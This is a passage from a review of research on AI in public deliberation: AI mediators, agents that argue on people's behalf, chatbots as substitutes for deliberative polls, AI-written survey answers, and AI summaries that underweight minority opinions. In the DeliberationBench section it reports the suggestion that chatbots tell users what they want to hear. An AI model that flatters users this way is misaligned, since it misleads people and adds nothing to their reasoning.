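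Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that high rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the AI found wording that nobody minded. This objection seems right, and the drop in division only partly answers it. Participants reported that their view had moved toward the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%, so a large part of the agreement was about the text.

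Keeping people apart also has a drawback. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. At America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans came to like each other more, which seems less likely among people who exchange written messages with a machine. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but point out that people may be more honest when they write privately.

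In the review, Tessler and colleagues also warn that the system could produce short, bland statements if it had to satisfy a thousand people instead of five. They propose working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, each with its own statement. The system would then look for agreement among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statement at each stage and see where their view had dropped out. Tessler and colleagues say the proposal still needs testing.

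Uneven participation may be a bigger problem when the questions are about AI rules. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. A company that used such a system to ask about its own models would therefore tend to lose the people most likely to object to those models.

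### Agents that argue for people

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) gives this as the reason to let an AI agent take part in a person's place. Google DeepMind tested the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). An agent interviews someone about a policy and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. A separate AI drafts the policy and revises it after each round of messages.

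The researchers first had agents write rules for governing swarms of AI agents, on behalf of invented people whom a language model also played. The agents agreed as soon as they could, and the invented people were nearly always satisfied. To create conflict, the researchers instead had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as four ways of protecting privacy. They measured an agent's influence by the similarity between the budget its person wanted and the one the group adopted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 25 for each, the gaps add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, and subtracting it from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

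Across 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred percentages, and if they spoke later. Telling an agent to use structured logic instead of personal stories and emotional appeals made no significant difference. The researchers ran another 6,000 deliberations with only Google's Gemini models and found the same pattern. The table shows the effect sizes from that second run. Its figures for message length and cooperation extend the researchers' estimates over the full range of instructions.

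| Change | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
| Logic instead of stories | About 0 |

The gain from asking for long messages instead of very short ones was more than half as large as the gain from having an agent in the discussion at all. A group's budget was 6.2 points closer to the wishes of someone with an agent in the group than to those of someone without one. Exaggerating a person's preferences worked no better than stating them accurately, so people had no reason to have their agents exaggerate.

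In a second experiment, 746 Americans each went through three procedures on different topics. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent interviewed them and argued for them, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they argued for themselves and 13.9 when an agent argued for them. The difference is statistically significant but small. Some of the movement in both cases is probably ordinary inconsistency.

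Even when people spoke for themselves, the other discussants were AI agents, so the result is only weak evidence about arguing with other humans. People who argued for themselves also skipped the interview, so the gap could come from taking part in the discussion, or it could arise because the interview had settled some people's views before the discussion began.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. Most felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a human discussion, which they had not experienced in the study.

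### Chatbots in place of other citizens

Hewitt and colleagues' DeliberationBench compares how talking with chatbots and taking part in deliberative polls change people's views on the same 65 proposals, 34 of which were about how chatbots should behave. The researchers assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with their model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

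On the whole, the chatbots raised support for the proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls and lowered it for those that had lost support. Conversations about travel had no such effect, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though people enjoyed some of them much more than others.

The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but after the chatbot conversations it was essentially unchanged (+0.03 points on a 0-to-10 scale). The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by about 0.1. This rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so it may have little to do with what people discussed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which a human opponent is less likely to do.

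These results may mean that facts and arguments account for part of the average shift in a deliberative poll, while bringing the parties closer requires contact with people who disagree. The comparison can't establish this, because ten minutes with a chatbot differs in many ways from a weekend of deliberation in a hotel. Hewitt and colleagues also note that a shift in the same direction doesn't show that people moved for the same reasons, and they warn against training models to match the polls.

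Flechtner's critique concerns discussions among AI agents with no humans present. It draws on 1,980 runs in which five agents considered topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs the agents discussed the topic, and in the rest they only answered a survey twice. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which rates features such as justification and respect. Human speakers at Europolis scored 2.98.

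The agents did much worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but by only 0.03 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The index measures whether people's views about what to do fit their views about the considerations. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely the two people's ratings of the considerations correlate, and how closely their rankings of the policies do. They average the gaps between these two correlations over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1, so an average gap of 0.3 gives an index of 0.4. A group can score well while disagreeing, provided its members disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations.

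The agents' views were also only about a third as diverse as the humans' at the start. During deliberation, the humans' views moved closer together, while the agents' moved slightly apart. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave agents value profiles drawn from real participants. This made the agents more diverse than the humans, but the index still did not improve.

The human assemblies are a demanding standard for agents that spoke for only two rounds, and the models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest. But the agents matched humans at justifying what they said while integrating their views much less, so judging a discussion by its justifications alone can mislead. Flechtner accepts AI as a tool that supports human reasoning but objects to treating it as an independent participant. The objection is weaker against an agent that has interviewed a real person and repeats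 what they said. It applies fully once the agent starts making concessions, because nobody knows whether the person would have made them.

### When an AI writes the reasons

A compulsory text box no longer guarantees that the respondent has thought of a reason. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants from an online research platform had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the sample was about 800 people, and about a quarter used AI only some of the time. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a higher figure from one laboratory, where up to 45% of submissions had evidently come through an AI. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to.

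Such figures combine very different uses of AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) distinguishes people who have an AI revise their answer, people who have it write the whole answer, and people who send an agent to complete the survey. Respondents who only want better grammar have still done the thinking. Any effect that writing a reason has on ratings should disappear when respondents paste in the question instead, because they skip that thinking.

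Reasons written entirely by AI could also mislead readers. If respondents ask ChatGPT why assistants should keep their political views to themselves, it may repeat the reasoning OpenAI trained it on. An OpenAI employee could then mistake the company's own reasoning for public support.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AI-written reasons can differ from people's. The researchers collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations and had language models comment on some of the same proposals. The table compares the claims in human comments with those in comments by one model, GPT-5 mini.

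| Share of claims | Humans | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Draw on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

Most of the models wrote comments that agreed most often with those from government bodies or industry and least often with those from labor unions. Telling the models to write as a particular kind of commenter did not remove the gap. However, the models were writing from scratch, and an AI's comment would presumably reflect more of a person's own experience if that person had described it first.

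Banning AI help would also have a drawback. According to *AI in Surveys*, an account of the study by Zhang and colleagues, people most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. A reason requirement puts these people at a disadvantage.

### What a summary leaves out

After a very large survey, a company's staff may have an AI summarize the explanations. At least seven US federal agencies already report using AI to analyze public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

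*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarize people's opinions, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. For each of two of the paper's questions, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Opinions that a program had identified as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04. Groups of opinions picked at random differed by no more than 0.002.

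Some loss is unavoidable, because a summary that gave every rare opinion as much space as a common one would misrepresent the whole. But a rare reason may be the one that exposes a flaw in a rule. The researchers think self-described minorities lose out partly because they write with less confidence or clarity, which would mean that summarizing again puts inarticulate people at a disadvantage. The order of the opinions made no difference. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100. The scores came from another model and correlated only moderately with human judgments.

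The Habermas Machine gave people with minority views more than proportional weight after they criticized its first draft. A company that summarizes a survey could likewise show respondents the summary and ask what is missing.

There is less direct evidence on whether summaries favor longer comments. In the closest experiments, by Anthis and colleagues, an AI drafted the budget from the agents' messages, and longer messages had more influence on the draft. An AI that condenses comments into a rule does a similar job, although a draft budget is not a summary.

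### Whether the advantage shrinks or moves

These tools seem likely to reduce the advantage of people who argue well, but give an advantage to people who know how to instruct an agent. In the simulations, structured arguments had no more influence than stories, so a warehouse worker's account of a father who believed every word could have done as well as a lawyer's case. But a lawyer who told an agent to write at length, concede slowly and name exact figures would have gained several points over a worker who left the settings alone. If everyone learned to do this, the advantage would largely cancel out, but discussions would be longer and agents slower to concede. Of the 746 participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

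The advantage of having a more persuasive agent should be easier to remove than the advantage of being eloquent. An organizer can't make everyone equally eloquent, but can give every agent the same word limit, rotate the speaking order and ask each person for figures during the interview. The agents also need to run on the same model. In the first set of simulations, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the other four models, so people who could pay for a better agent might get more of what they wanted.

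Equal settings would not help someone whose agent has misunderstood them. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to explain their views or write in nonstandard English, and so may favor "more articulate participants". People whose preferences it predicts poorly can still rank the statements they see and criticize the winner, but the simulated election may already have eliminated the statement they would have liked best. An agent that interviews people has an advantage here because it can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague.

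All the evidence on influence comes from invented people whose agents received their instructions at random. In the experiment with real participants, the researchers also assigned the agents' behavior. So it is unknown whether graduates would write better instructions than other people if everyone wrote their own, and how large the resulting gap would be.
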